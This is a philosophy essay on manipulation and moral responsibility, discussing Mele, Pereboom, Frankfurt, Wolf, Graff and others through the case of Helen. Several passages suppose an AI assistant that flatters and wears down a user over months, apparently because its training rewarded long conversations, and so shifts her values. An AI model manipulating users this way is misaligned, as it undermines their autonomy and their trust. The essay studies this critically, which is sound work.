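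Beth deliberates as well as Ann does, and she wants to be moved by the desires that move her, as Frankfurt requires. Yet, as *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018) notes, she seems not to be responsible for what she does, at least at first. Mele's later story of Chuck and Sally makes the contrast starker. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it, which he deliberately got rid of. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she finds it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason not to kill him if she can get away with it, and she does so that afternoon.

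De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, expect many readers to hold Chuck responsible for the murder he commits but not Sally for hers, even though the two may be equally able to recognise and respond to reasons. If those readers are right, having that ability at the time of the murder isn't enough to make someone responsible for it.

Mele also imagines psychologists giving Chuck the values Sally used to have, after which he does charitable things he would never have considered before. Many people would deny him credit, just as they deny that Sally deserves blame, so the badness of her new values doesn't explain their reaction to Sally. This matters for Helen's case because there is nothing wrong with putting one's family first.

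### What historical accounts can and can't explain

Mele's explanation is historical. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets it out, a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of these are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having values like that.
3. A very recent intervention, which the person neither agreed to nor is responsible for, bypassed his or her capacities for control and radically changed those values, so that the action became attractive.
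4. As a result, the person either can't bring himself or herself to do otherwise, much as Luther couldn't, or can do so only because of values that the intervention put there and that are radically unlike the erased ones.

Sally meets all four conditions. Helen doesn't meet the first, because her old values never stopped her from wanting to turn down a promotion for her family's sake. Beth probably doesn't either, since she must sometimes have wanted to spend a weekend on philosophy. Helen and Beth might still not be responsible, because there may be ways of being excused other than meeting these conditions. But Sally's case is much stronger evidence than theirs that history matters, and it would be a mistake to assume that the verdict on Sally also applies to Helen.

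Accounts like Mele's concentrate on attitudes that people acquired in the wrong way. De Marco (2021), in *Historical moral responsibility and manipulation via deletion*, considers manipulation that removes attitudes. Suppose the intervention in variant D added nothing and only erased Helen's ambition. Her love for her family, which is decades old and developed in the ordinary way, now always prevails because nothing opposes it. None of the attitudes she acts on has a faulty origin. Mele's fourth condition doesn't help, because it refers to values the intervention produced, and this intervention produced none.

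Helen's complaint seems no weaker in this version than in the original. A historical account therefore has to cover the whole ranking, including anything that has dropped out of it. An assistant could also produce this kind of change slowly, without praising family life, by responding with little enthusiasm whenever Helen talked about a problem at work that excited her.

### From a button to an upbringing

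Derk Pereboom's argument from four cases of manipulation is meant to show that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. It is also useful for deciding where manipulation ends and ordinary influence begins, because each case differs only a little from the next. In all of them, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. He wants to do it, he approves of wanting to, and he would have responded to some reasons against it. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, describes the cases in this order:

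- Case 1: just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He wouldn't have decided this otherwise.
- Case 2: the neuroscientists create Plum and program him as a baby, so that thirty years later he reasons in the same egoistic way.
- Case 3: nobody tampers with Plum's brain, but his community trains him rigorously to reason egoistically.
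- Case 4: Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and his genes and circumstances lead him to the same decision.

Pereboom claims that no difference between neighbouring cases affects responsibility, so anyone who excuses Plum in Case 1 must also excuse him in Case 4. Anyone who excuses Plum in Case 1 but holds people responsible in ordinary life has to find a difference between two neighbouring cases that does affect responsibility.

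In Case 1, Plum already had a settled way of reasoning, which the button overrode, while in Case 2 he had no earlier way of reasoning to override. Mele's kind of account therefore excuses people more easily in cases like the first than in cases like the second. In Mele's purer version of the second case, a goddess called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain action thirty years later. Nothing bypasses Ernie's capacities for control, because he had none when Diana created the zygote. Fischer accepts the consequence and treats Ernie as responsible and Sally as not responsible.

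Cases 2 and 3 also differ. In Case 3 the community has to teach Plum, so its influence passes through his understanding, and he might have misunderstood it or rebelled. The only obvious difference between Cases 3 and 4 is that in Case 4 nobody is trying to make him egoistic.

*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) distinguishes Case 1 from the cases that follow it, for a reason unrelated to character. It argues that when another agent intervenes directly in the process that leads to an action, the process no longer counts as an exercise of the person's own intentional agency. If this is right, Plum in Case 1 didn't kill White intentionally, so we needn't ask whether he did it freely. The argument doesn't obviously extend to Helen in variant D, since the intervention was over before she began thinking about the directorship.

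Variant C combines features of two cases in Pereboom's series. It uses the method of Case 3, because the assistant worked slowly and used approval, as a community does, but its timing is closer to that of Case 1, because Helen was already an adult with settled priorities. If responsibility depends mainly on whether an influence passes through a person's understanding, she is about as responsible as someone with a one-sided upbringing, but if it depends mainly on whether the influence overrides a settled outlook, she has more of an excuse. Teaching mostly happens in childhood, before a person's outlook is settled, so these two considerations usually support the same verdict, and ordinary practice gives little guidance about how to weigh them when they conflict.

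### Accepting that the manipulated person is responsible

One can also hold that Plum is responsible even in Case 1. McKenna named this the hard-line reply, and called attempts to find a relevant difference between the manipulated person and an ordinary one soft-line replies. Frankfurt takes the hard line on nearly all such cases. He thinks a manipulator could give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what they do because of it, just as if natural forces had produced it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* likewise concludes that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are to blame.

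McKenna takes a more cautious approach and runs Pereboom's series backwards. An open-minded person considering Case 4 has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible, and so should be undecided. If the neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should be undecided about Case 1 too. McKenna thinks our stronger reaction to Case 1 is unreliable, since our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and the case is far from ordinary. He was defending Frankfurt's position on behalf of others, and later developed a historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility*.

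Real people sometimes change as suddenly as Beth did. McKenna points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report that their priorities changed in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled. Such examples are the best argument for the hard line in Helen's case. Suppose she had put her career first until the day her son was born, and her family first from then on. Nobody would say the new value wasn't hers, even though she never weighed the considerations and the change was as abrupt as in variant D.

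But the comparison isn't exact. The birth of her son gave Helen an excellent new reason to care more about her family, and her change of priorities was at least roughly what the new situation called for, whereas the intervention in variant D gave her no new reason. A proper test of the hard line would require a real person whose values reversed overnight when nothing important had changed, and we might well wonder whether that person was ill.

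Moore argues against the hard line by starting from the opposite case, one in which everyone agrees that the agent isn't responsible. A mad scientist takes control of Plum's arm and makes it shoot White, whom Plum has no wish to kill. The scientist then moves his intervention back through the causes of the arm's movement, one step at a time, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. If no single step makes Plum responsible, he isn't responsible at the end. Defenders of the hard line can answer that one of the steps does matter. Once the scientist intervenes early enough, he only influences Plum's reasoning instead of replacing it, and Plum can again weigh what he is about to do. This answer seems right, but it depends on a distinction between replacing and influencing someone's reasoning that is hard to draw precisely.

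McKenna also extends to actions the distinction he suggested for Jason, the charity worker. He holds that manipulated people are fully responsible for what they do afterwards, but not for the character they act from. On this view, Helen in variant D must answer for turning down the directorship, but not for becoming the kind of person who would. Ann must answer for both, and Beth only for the work she now does. This is a sensible position on answerability, and in taking it McKenna concedes much of what defenders of historical accounts claim about authorship.

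### Less to blame, but not blameless

Helen's answerability might also be a matter of degree. Björnsson's *Quality of will and radical value reversals* describes Billy, a good father of three small children who would never have neglected them for his own pleasure. Manipulators give him selfish values overnight. In the morning he leaves the children, the eldest aged five, alone at home and plays golf. He could have stayed, and he knows what is at stake.

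For Björnsson, people are to blame for something bad if it happened, in a normal way, because their will fell short of what morality demanded of them. A person's will is better or worse depending on how well the person responds to the available reasons, so this is a relative of the reasons-responsiveness test. It includes no condition about history. It can still explain why Billy is less to blame than a man who became selfish through years of small choices:

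- What we can demand of people depends on what they are capable of, and Billy's new values make it harder for him to put the children first. He therefore falls less far short of what we can demand.
- The other man's golf outing is the result of many earlier failures as well as the latest one. Billy has no earlier failures, because the manipulation cut the connection between his conduct and the person he used to be.

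Björnsson admits that this doesn't account for the intuition that Billy isn't to blame at all, and tries to explain the intuition away. When lightning burns down a house, most people say the lightning caused the fire, while a fire engineer may blame the missing lightning rod. Similarly, an overnight reversal of values is so striking that we treat it as the explanation for what Billy did, and see his selfishness as only an intermediate step. If we concentrate on Billy, who could have stayed at home, he begins to look blameworthy again. Björnsson reports being torn, and other people seem to be too. In a survey by Mele, the average agreement that such a person is responsible was a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

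This explains why people waver, but it doesn't show which perspective on the case is right. Björnsson argues that the everyday perspective is right, because we ordinarily judge people by their will without asking what produced it. But we ordinarily have no reason to ask, since people's values are very rarely replaced overnight.

Martin Montminy and Daniel Tinney reach a similar verdict on Plum for a different reason. According to De Marco and Cyr, Montminy and Tinney think the button in Case 1 makes Plum less blameworthy because it makes doing the right thing harder for him, so that he refrains from killing in only a small proportion of similar situations. This account treats reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree, and one can apply it without knowing anything about the button. It gives little reason to consider Helen less blameworthy in variant D, since she can still reason and act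 on reasons as well as she ever did.

Fischer distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness, which Björnsson's account does not separate. He holds that in some of Pereboom's cases Plum is responsible for killing White but not blameworthy. The distinction worked well for Fred, whose phobia kept him from his daughter's wedding, but it works less well for a deliberate murder. If Plum controlled what he did and knew what he was doing, the only plausible excuse is how he became so egoistic. That fits Fischer's view that the origin of people's values can affect blame.

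In a later paper, Fischer suggests that we hesitate to hold manipulated people responsible because we notice that they lack autonomy, but that responsibility doesn't require autonomy. This explanation fits Helen's case better than any claim about blame, since she has done nothing wrong. In variant D, she can be answerable for her decision even though the value behind it is not autonomously hers.

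### What people respond to in these stories

Much of the argument depends on intuitions, and Murray and Lombrozo (2017) investigated what produces them in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. They separated manipulation into its components and tested them one at a time in seven experiments, each with 480 American participants recruited online. Each participant read one version of one of six stories in which a first cause leads a second to bring about someone's death.

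In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside in Manhattan. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks the table over on to Cedric, who dies. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee and the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded, does the same thing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the businessman caused the death, acted of his own free will, was morally responsible and deserved blame. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings, with these results for versions in which the businessman meant to kill:

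| What the more manipulative version added | Rating of the manipulated person without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once (tourist with drug instead of a pigeon) | 5.74 | 3.52 |
| The manipulator intends the person's action, but not the death | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The manipulator also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The manipulator uses a drug or similar means instead of changing the person's surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

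Three other features made no significant difference to how people judged the businessman: whether the first cause was a human being or an animal or object, whether the tourist dropped the nut on purpose, and whether the tourist foresaw what would happen.

Bypassing the businessman's own reasoning had by far the largest effect of any single feature, and was the only one that brought the average rating below the midpoint of the scale. Ratings of free will fell most, from 5.23 to 2.78. Murray and Lombrozo also found in several experiments that the businessman's intention to kill made people rate the *tourist* as less responsible, even though he couldn't have influenced the tourist, who acted first. So a manipulator's intentions reduce the other person's responsibility partly because people divide responsibility between two people who want the same outcome. The manipulator reduced the other person's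 responsibility significantly more than that person reduced the manipulator's only when the manipulation bypassed the person's reasoning.

They explain the pattern by how firmly an outcome depends on a person's own mind. A tourist determined to kill Cedric would find another way if the first failed. The more firmly the death depends on the tourist's plans, the less it depends on what the businessman wants.

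Murray and Lombrozo report a similar finding by Adam Feltz, whose participants gave significantly different ratings to all four of Pereboom's cases, but on average denied responsibility only in the case of direct manipulation. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, also found in three experiments that a substantial number of people don't hold agents responsible if they were manipulated in the past. Of those who read about a character named Sally who had been manipulated, 58 per cent disagreed that she was morally responsible, compared with 2.9 per cent of those who read a version without the manipulation. About a third of those who read about the manipulation still held her responsible, so Frankfurt's view isn't confined to philosophers.

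For Helen, these results support treating variant D differently from variant C, since the assistant in C worked on her surroundings more than on her brain. They don't settle how to judge either variant, because the stories were about killings and no participant judged a case of six months of flattery. The drug in the stories also produced a sudden urge, whereas Helen acquired a value she has lived by ever since. Another finding bears on variant B. According to Murray and Lombrozo, Chandra Sripada suggests that people excuse manipulated agents partly because indoctrination distorts the information available to those agents, and partly because the action doesn't reflect who they really are.

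### Whether somebody has to intend the change

The tourist's intentions lowered the businessman's rating by about half a point at most, which suggests that they matter somewhat. Some philosophers think such intentions are decisive. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, use the term "manipulator-focused" for views on which Sally lacks responsibility because she was subject to another agent's will. Several defenders of these views compare manipulated people to puppets.

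AI systems pose a difficulty for such views, because people disagree about whether an AI has a will or intends anything. Suppose the company behind Helen's assistant trained it to keep users talking, without considering their priorities. If only something with a will can turn Helen into a puppet, we would have to know whether the assistant has one before we could say whether her value is her own. Yet she would have read the same messages and changed in the same way whether or not it had a will. Intention seems to bear on a separate question, about who wronged her and who should be held accountable.

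Gideon Yaffe's version avoids some of this difficulty. He imagines someone confining a child to a dark room and conditioning him to be docile so that he will never rebel against the monarch. Another child ends up in the same conditions through bad luck. They grow up alike, but Yaffe thinks that only the first is less free because of what happened. His captor monitors his development and would correct him if he strayed, so fewer lives are open to him than to the unlucky child, whom nobody would correct.

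The tracking is what matters here, and Yaffe allows that it can take place without an intention. An assistant might therefore qualify even if it has no mind. In variant C, the assistant kept pushing Helen back onto the same course by flattering her and wearing her down. We could test for this by changing what users tell an assistant and seeing whether it compensates, without first deciding whether it wants anything.

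De Marco and Cyr raise three problems for Yaffe's explanation. First, Natalie is exactly like Sally, except that an electromagnetic storm changed her values while she slept. Many people will think that she is no more responsible than Sally is, although nobody tracked her. Second, Sally's psychologists didn't need to watch her afterwards, and they might have died as soon as they finished. One could reply that such skilled manipulators did all the necessary tracking while planning the operation. Third, in Frankfurt's example, Black watches Jones and stands ready to correct him, just as the child's captor does, yet Jones seems fully responsible because Black never has to act.

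The last problem shows that the thing to look for in an AI system is the correcting it actually does, since that is what counts against a person's ownership of a value. In the modified variant A, the assistant was ready to flatter Helen but never had to. It tracked her as closely as the assistant in variant C did, but if Frankfurt is right, her value is no less her own.

Xiaofei Liu defends manipulator-focused views with a case that has no manipulator. Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals emitted at random by a machine that no agent designed or controls. The signals shape his character, values and reasoning, but by chance he thinks like an ordinary person, and eventually he kills White. People usually take such cases to show that removing responsibility doesn't require a manipulator, because Plum still doesn't seem responsible. Liu thinks he is responsible, since the random signals are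 just another cause outside his control, like the causes of anyone's character. Liu then presents a dilemma for those who appeal to bypassing. If they excuse Plum, they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world, and if they don't, they have adopted the hard line.

De Marco replies that the story leaves out the details that matter. If the signals suddenly transform a Plum who could never have wanted to kill anyone, Mele's four conditions excuse him, but they don't excuse ordinary people, who have never been through anything similar. Milder signals may not excuse a person. Mele describes Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months and has a few resistible urges every day. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him one more urge a day, and he yields to about one in twenty of these. It is hard to believe that Carl is responsible for the snacks he eats because of natural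 urges but not for those he eats because of the added ones.

If De Marco is right, we can judge an AI system's influence as we would judge the radio signals, without settling disagreements about the system's intentions. We ask how far the influence bypassed a person's judgement, how suddenly and radically it changed their values, and what the person could still do about it. By these measures, an assistant that makes Helen slightly keener to leave work on time is like Carl's manipulator. The assistant in variant C did much more than that, but less than Sally's psychologists.

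One might still call the assistant's conduct manipulation. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts of manipulation require a manipulative intention or attitude, which is often missing when an algorithm selects what people see online. Graff concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for this kind of influence. Jessica Pepp and colleagues would rather change the concept, by defining manipulation without reference to the manipulator's state of mind. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains the approach with an algorithm that recommends extreme right-wing propaganda videos, although its engineer never intended this. On this account, the algorithm is manipulative because it shows people these videos partly because doing so tends to get them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. A stranger's looks may also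 have a powerful effect on someone, but that isn't manipulation, since the effect is not why the stranger looks that way.

On this definition, Helen's assistant manipulated her if it flattered her partly because flattery gets people to do what they wouldn't rationally have chosen. This could easily be true of a system whose training rewarded long conversations. But such a system would have flattered her because it kept her talking, and her new priorities may be a side effect, because in the evenings she mostly talked about home. The assistant would then have manipulated her into talking and changed her values by accident. Her values would still have changed just as much, and reasons would have played no larger part in the change. So the definition is useful for criticising the system, but whether Helen's value is her own depends on what the flattery did to her.

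### Manipulation without surgery

Nobody can yet rewrite a person's values overnight, but Moody argues in *The Manipulationist Threat to Moral Responsibility* that something close to it happens all the time. Moody's example is Antonio, a relative who announces at family gatherings that vaccines cause autism and that the election was stolen. We naturally hold Antonio responsible for acting on these beliefs. But psychologists have found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps the choice they made for another, are more inclined to believe what they have heard repeatedly, and favour evidence for what they already think. Moody infers that we are much easier to manipulate than we suppose, particularly through social media.

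Moody calls this "valuational manipulation" because it targets the preferences, beliefs and desires that people reason with. Moody argues, roughly, that theories of responsibility compatible with determinism judge an action, directly or indirectly, by how it relates to these attitudes. Deep-self theories, for instance, judge it by whether it expresses what the person really values. If a manipulator has shaped Antonio's attitudes by bypassing his rational control, his actions can still match them perfectly. Moody thinks that neither deep-self theories nor reasons-responsiveness theories can then explain why he is still responsible, or why he is excused.

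The argument is strong against deep-self theories without a historical condition, since their only standard is the values Antonio now has. It also exposes a weakness in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, because manipulation can affect the standard by which their imaginary interviewer judges him. The interviewer allows for a person's own values and beliefs, so if Antonio believes that doctors are lying, it makes sense for him to ignore what they say.

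But Fischer and Ravizza can answer Moody better than he allows. They also require the pattern to be at least minimally grounded in reality, and this requirement doesn't depend on Antonio's beliefs. More importantly, the psychological effects that Moody cites are only tendencies. Someone who finds a claim more credible after hearing it ten times may still drop it when a trusted friend shows him that it is false. If Antonio would do that, he responds to reasons now, and he is answerable for what he says at dinner even though repetition helped him come to believe it. If no evidence from any source could move him, Fischer and Ravizza can excuse him because he can no longer recognise a certain range of reasons. But they can't excuse him *just because* of how he came by the belief, and the case of Carl and his snacks suggests that they shouldn't.

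Moody's argument is stronger as a claim about how values change. A person who responds to reasons well enough to be answerable may still have acquired much of what they care about in ways that had little to do with reasons, and may be unable to tell which parts. Helen could be in this position in variant C, as could anyone who has spent years reading a feed that repeats the same message. Evidence of such effects would then count against her authorship of the value, but she would still be answerable for acting on it.

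Moody concludes instead that we should justify blame by its effects. It may be right to blame Antonio because blaming him will do some good. This makes the manipulation irrelevant to whether we may blame him, but it doesn't help someone in Helen's position. Even if her colleagues' resentment led her to hand over her projects better, she still wouldn't know whether her new priorities were her own.

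## Capacity accounts and the demand that values fit the person

Helen might learn more by asking what she is able to do now than by retracing how she changed. Fischer and Ravizza test the mechanism behind an action. Several other philosophers test the person instead, which avoids disputes about where a mechanism begins and ends. These philosophers hold that people are responsible because they have a certain capacity, but disagree about what that capacity is and which reasons it has to track.

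### Being able to see what is good

Susan Wolf sets the most demanding standard in *Freedom within Reason* (1990), where she argues that responsible people can recognise what is true and good and act because of it. Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interviewer judges each person's answers largely by that person's own values. Wolf also requires that the person be able to revise those values in response to what is actually worth valuing. JoJo, the dictator's son, might explain coherently when he tortures people and when he lets them go, but he would fail Wolf's test because he can't see what is wrong with torture.

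This standard leads Wolf to conclude that blame requires that the person could have done otherwise, but praise doesn't. She imagines two people on two beaches who each see a child struggling in the water and swim out to help. One could have stayed on the beach and the other couldn't. If the second swimmer couldn't stay because she saw so clearly that the child needed her, it would be strange to give her less credit. But someone who can't help doing wrong lacks the power to act well, which Wolf's test requires.

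The asymmetry has surprising results for manipulated people. Sally, who woke up with a murderer's values, is to blame for killing George only if she could still see that killing him was wrong and act on that. Chuck, who now has Sally's old, kind values, passes Wolf's test if he helps people because he sees that their needs matter. He then deserves credit that many readers would refuse him. Wolf could reply, with some plausibility, that it makes no difference how he came to see this. If a drug cured JoJo of his blindness to other people's pain, even his victims' families might come to respect him for what he did afterwards, though probably slowly.

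To apply Wolf's test to Helen, we need a view about which ranking of work and family is better, and Wolf assumes that such a view can be correct or mistaken. But Wolf also accepts that more than one way of living may be good. If an engineer can reasonably put either first, Helen met the standard both before and after the conversations, so the test gives us no reason to object to the change or to welcome it. The test shows that she can tell a good life from a bad one, but it doesn't explain why she now leads this good life instead of the other.

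### What it takes to be able

Dana Nelkin defends a related view in *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011). She holds that people are responsible for what they do when they are able to recognise good reasons and act on them. She agrees with Wolf that blame requires an alternative but praise does not. She argues that someone who is to blame for an act ought not to have done it, and that someone who ought not to have done it was able not to. So nobody is to blame for what they couldn't avoid. A parallel argument about praise would prove only that the person was able to do what they did, so it gives no reason to think that praise requires an alternative.

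Much then depends on what "able" means. Earlier compatibilists, who thought that people can be free even if determinism is true, held that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this fails with the case of Danielle, who has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who doesn't know this, brings home a blond Labrador and a black one and tells her to pick whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so the compatibilist account implies that she was able to, but she wasn't. In all four variants of Helen's case, she would likewise have accepted the directorship if she had wanted it, but that doesn't tell us whether she could have come to want it.

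Nelkin's own answer is that a person is able to do something if she has the capacities it requires and nothing actually interferes with her using them. This allows her to say that Jones, in Frankfurt's example, could have refrained, since Black did not interfere, though one may feel that Jones couldn't really have refrained because he would never have succeeded. Nelkin's sense of "able" is still useful for Helen, because an influence can interfere with a person's use of her capacities while leaving the capacities themselves intact.

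In joint work with David Brink, Nelkin separates competence from situational control. Competence is the person's power to recognise reasons and conform to them. Situational control depends on whether the circumstances give the person a fair opportunity to use that power. A bank clerk held at gunpoint is as competent as he was before, but he has no fair opportunity to protect the bank's money. In variant C, Helen may have been competent throughout, while the flattery and fatigue made it harder for her to use her competence during the evenings. The interference was only partial, though, because she was still free to think about her priorities on the train to work.

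### Testing the whole person

Michael McKenna moves responsiveness from the mechanism back to the agent, which seems more natural, since Helen recognises reasons and her deliberation doesn't. The reasons that matter in his *Reasons-Responsiveness, Agents, and Mechanisms* (2013) are much like those in Fischer and Ravizza's account, so the agent doesn't need the grasp of the true and the good that Wolf requires.

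The case of Jones and Black led Fischer and Ravizza to assess the responsiveness of the mechanism rather than the agent. McKenna tries to show that an agent can be responsive even when he has no alternative. One way to defend this is to treat Black as part of Jones's surroundings. Black would have prevented Jones from acting on a good reason to refrain, but his presence did not reduce Jones's own ability to see such a reason and be moved by it, just as a locked door keeps someone in a room without affecting their ability to walk.

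An agent-based test makes variant B simpler to judge. We no longer have to choose between a narrow description of the process and a wide one that includes the assistant, because the assistant isn't part of Helen however we describe her. She passes the test because she would recognise the cost of her mother's care as soon as anyone mentioned it.

But people who generally respond well to reasons sometimes do things in a state in which they don't. A judge with excellent judgement might sleepwalk into the street. The test has to consider her as she is while sleepwalking, so we must again decide which of her present features belong to her, much as Fischer predicted for Carl Ginet's similar proposal. Values make this harder still, because once Helen has the new ranking, it is part of the agent we are testing. In variant D she is a responsive person who puts her family first, and the test doesn't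 detect that anything happened in the night. Detecting it would require a further condition about her history, such as the one McKenna proposes elsewhere.

### The same person in different circumstances

Manuel Vargas doubts that people have a single capacity for responding to reasons that stays the same across situations. In *Building Better Beings* (2013) he ties the capacity to particular circumstances and particular kinds of moral consideration. Someone has it for a given kind of consideration and circumstance if she can detect such considerations there and govern her conduct by them. It is enough that she would do so in a suitable proportion of similar situations. How large that proportion must be depends on the purpose of praise and blame, which Vargas thinks is to make people better at noticing moral considerations and acting on them.

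Experiments on when people help strangers make the idea plausible. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk, and on the way each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Most of the late students were probably capable, in general, of seeing that a man needed help. On Vargas's view, we can ask whether people have that capacity to a sufficient degree while they are in a hurry.

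Vargas's account is about moral considerations, but it extends naturally to other reasons. Helen may be able to weigh the case for her career well on a Saturday with her sister, but not at eleven at night after an hour of praise for being a devoted mother. On this view, she lacks the capacity at eleven, rather than having it and failing to use it, and she regains it by morning. If her ranking changed almost entirely in those late sessions, it changed in circumstances where she couldn't properly assess it, even though anyone who met her at work would think her judgement excellent. Whoever designs the circumstances also bears some of the responsibility, because the design helps determine what people in them can do.

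The difficulty is how finely to divide circumstances. If we describe them in complete detail, down to the wording of the last compliment, the only similar situations are ones in which Helen does exactly what she did, and every failure becomes an incapacity that excuses her. If we describe them loosely, as "conversations in the evening", we may miss the difference between an argument and a flattering remark. Vargas can say that we should use whatever division makes praise and blame most useful. That is a workable rule for holding people responsible, but Helen wants to know whether the ranking is hers, and that shouldn't depend on what it is useful to blame people for.

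### Having a capacity and using it

Helen could keep every capacity that Wolf, Nelkin, McKenna and Vargas describe, and one of her values could still have formed without her using any of them. Similarly, a skilled proofreader's page may go to the printer uncorrected because the courier took it before she read it. Her skill is then no evidence that the page is free of errors.

For actions, the difference often doesn't matter. If a driver doesn't check his mirror when he is able to and has every opportunity, we blame him for not checking. He is answerable for that failure because he had the capacity to check. The same reasoning applies to what Helen does with her new value. If she leaves a colleague without needed help to get home by five, she can't defend herself by saying she didn't think about the colleague.

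It doesn't work for the claim that she is the value's author, which depends on what she actually did. Her general capacities may be the same in all four variants, but the variants differ in how much opportunity she had to use them and how far she did:

- In variant A she had every opportunity and took it.
- In variant B she used her capacities fully, on a one-sided selection of considerations.
- In variant C she had little opportunity in the evenings and more in the daytime, and used her capacities hardly at all.
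- In variant D she had no opportunity, because she was asleep.

A test of capacity alone, however strict, therefore can't tell these variants apart. Raising the standard from McKenna's to Wolf's would change which people pass, but Helen would still get the same verdict in all four.

Being able to weigh her family against her career differs from a disposition like the fragility of a glass, because it includes settling what to do about what one notices. When a stone hits a glass, the glass breaks, with no further step at which it might have used its fragility or left it unused. Helen's disposition to feel warmly towards people who praise her is similar, and in variant C it operated every evening. The assistant could set off those feelings without her settling anything.

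Not every value needs this kind of attention. Rafael came to care about football by living in Munich during a tournament. He never weighed the matter, and nobody would suggest that he give up his new enthusiasm. Helen's ranking is different because it determines what she gives up when her values conflict, and because it replaced a ranking she had thought about.

### Responding to reasons and holding together

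If working long hours and being at home are both good ways for Helen to live, she could use these capacities fully, responding faultlessly to the reasons for each, and still not have settled which life is hers. Graff takes this point from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that autonomous people partly author their own lives. Someone who only ever did what there was good reason to do wouldn't yet be determining her own course.

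In Graff's account, autonomy belongs primarily to a person's life, and to single decisions insofar as they contribute to it. Graff therefore proposes two conditions for autonomy. One is that the person can act, often enough, for normative reasons, not just for what she takes to be reasons. A man who goes to a dentist to have his toothache treated is mistaken about his reasons if the dentist bribed her way through dental school and doesn't know how to treat it. Graff requires this because a person's attitudes can agree with one another and still all be products of manipulation or oppression. The standard example is a wife who has learned to subordinate all her wishes to her husband's and is content to do so. Unlike Wolf, Graff takes no side on whether a person's reasons depend on facts about the good or on what she would want after deliberating rationally.

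The other condition is that her decisions cohere, often enough, with her commitments and projects, and these with her broader plans for her life. Graff's example is Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Her decision could come from a vague feeling that French would be a good idea, without any theory of what matters most. But once she has made it, she has more reason to study on a given Tuesday than she had before, and going to a concert instead now means giving something up. Her life is considerably less autonomous if she keeps ending up at concerts for a year without ever deciding to drop French, though a single concert makes little difference.

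An influence can damage the competence that either condition requires, or it can leave the competence intact and create circumstances in which nobody could expect the person to use it well. Graff's two conditions therefore give four ways to undermine autonomy:

| | Responding to normative reasons | Coherence with commitments and plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Damaging the person's competence** | Weakening the ability to respond to reasons, such as the ability to tell truth from falsehood or to deliberate rationally | Weakening the ability to form coherent projects and follow them through, for example by eroding self-esteem |
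| **Creating bad conditions for using it** | Presenting things that aren't reasons as if they were, through falsehoods or misleading framing | Strongly tempting the person to act for reasons that don't cohere with her commitments, for example by playing on a passing mood |

Graff admits that the boundaries are somewhat artificial, since people who can never use a competence may lose it. Both conditions are also matters of degree. The bottom right cell is the most distinctive, because it covers influence that gives a person a good reason. Graff adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Noggle. A man thinks for a long time about where to give his limited money and decides on protecting the environment. An acquaintance who knows this describes starving children to him in vivid detail. The children's hunger is a real reason to give to famine relief, yet the acquaintance is making it harder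 for the man to act on his decision.

Graff developed the account for social media, and it fits decisions that go against a person's lasting commitments. Helen's case is harder to fit. In the first few weeks of variant C, she might have turned down a work trip in a glow of approval and regretted it by Friday. That decision would belong in the bottom right cell. By the sixth month she has no regrets, because she no longer has the commitment that the trip would have served. Her decisions are now more consistent with one another than they were in the spring. Graff recognises that the effect can reach the commitments themselves. If Alice never gets round to French, she may start to question the commitment, and eventually whether she is a person who is curious about languages. But Graff leaves the effects on a person's identity to other writers.

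### A dispute about shifts that nobody notices

In discussing the authenticity of values, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) focus mainly on changes of this kind. Their paper, *Autonomy by Design*, considers people who use AI systems to help with decisions in a particular field, such as medicine or recruitment. These people may act against values they still hold. For example, a manager committed to treating applicants fairly might use a biased filter to reduce 250 applications to half a dozen interviews. Buijsman and colleagues worry more that the values themselves will change. Over several years, the manager might come to value the same traits in candidates that the filter selects for.

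Their argument turns on a person's practical identity, meaning the central commitments and values that shape how the person sees the world, deliberates and acts:

1. A change of values is authentic only if the person can judge how well it fits this identity.
2. People can judge a change only if they are able to become aware of it.
3. There is evidence that people take on an AI system's biases and opinions without realising it.
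4. So changes can build up that people have no chance to assess, and these may leave them with values that are not authentically theirs.

Buijsman and colleagues consider this worse than losing a skill. People can often recover a skill by doing without the system for a while. Someone whose values have changed is less likely to notice, and if she does try to change back, her new values will compete with the old ones.

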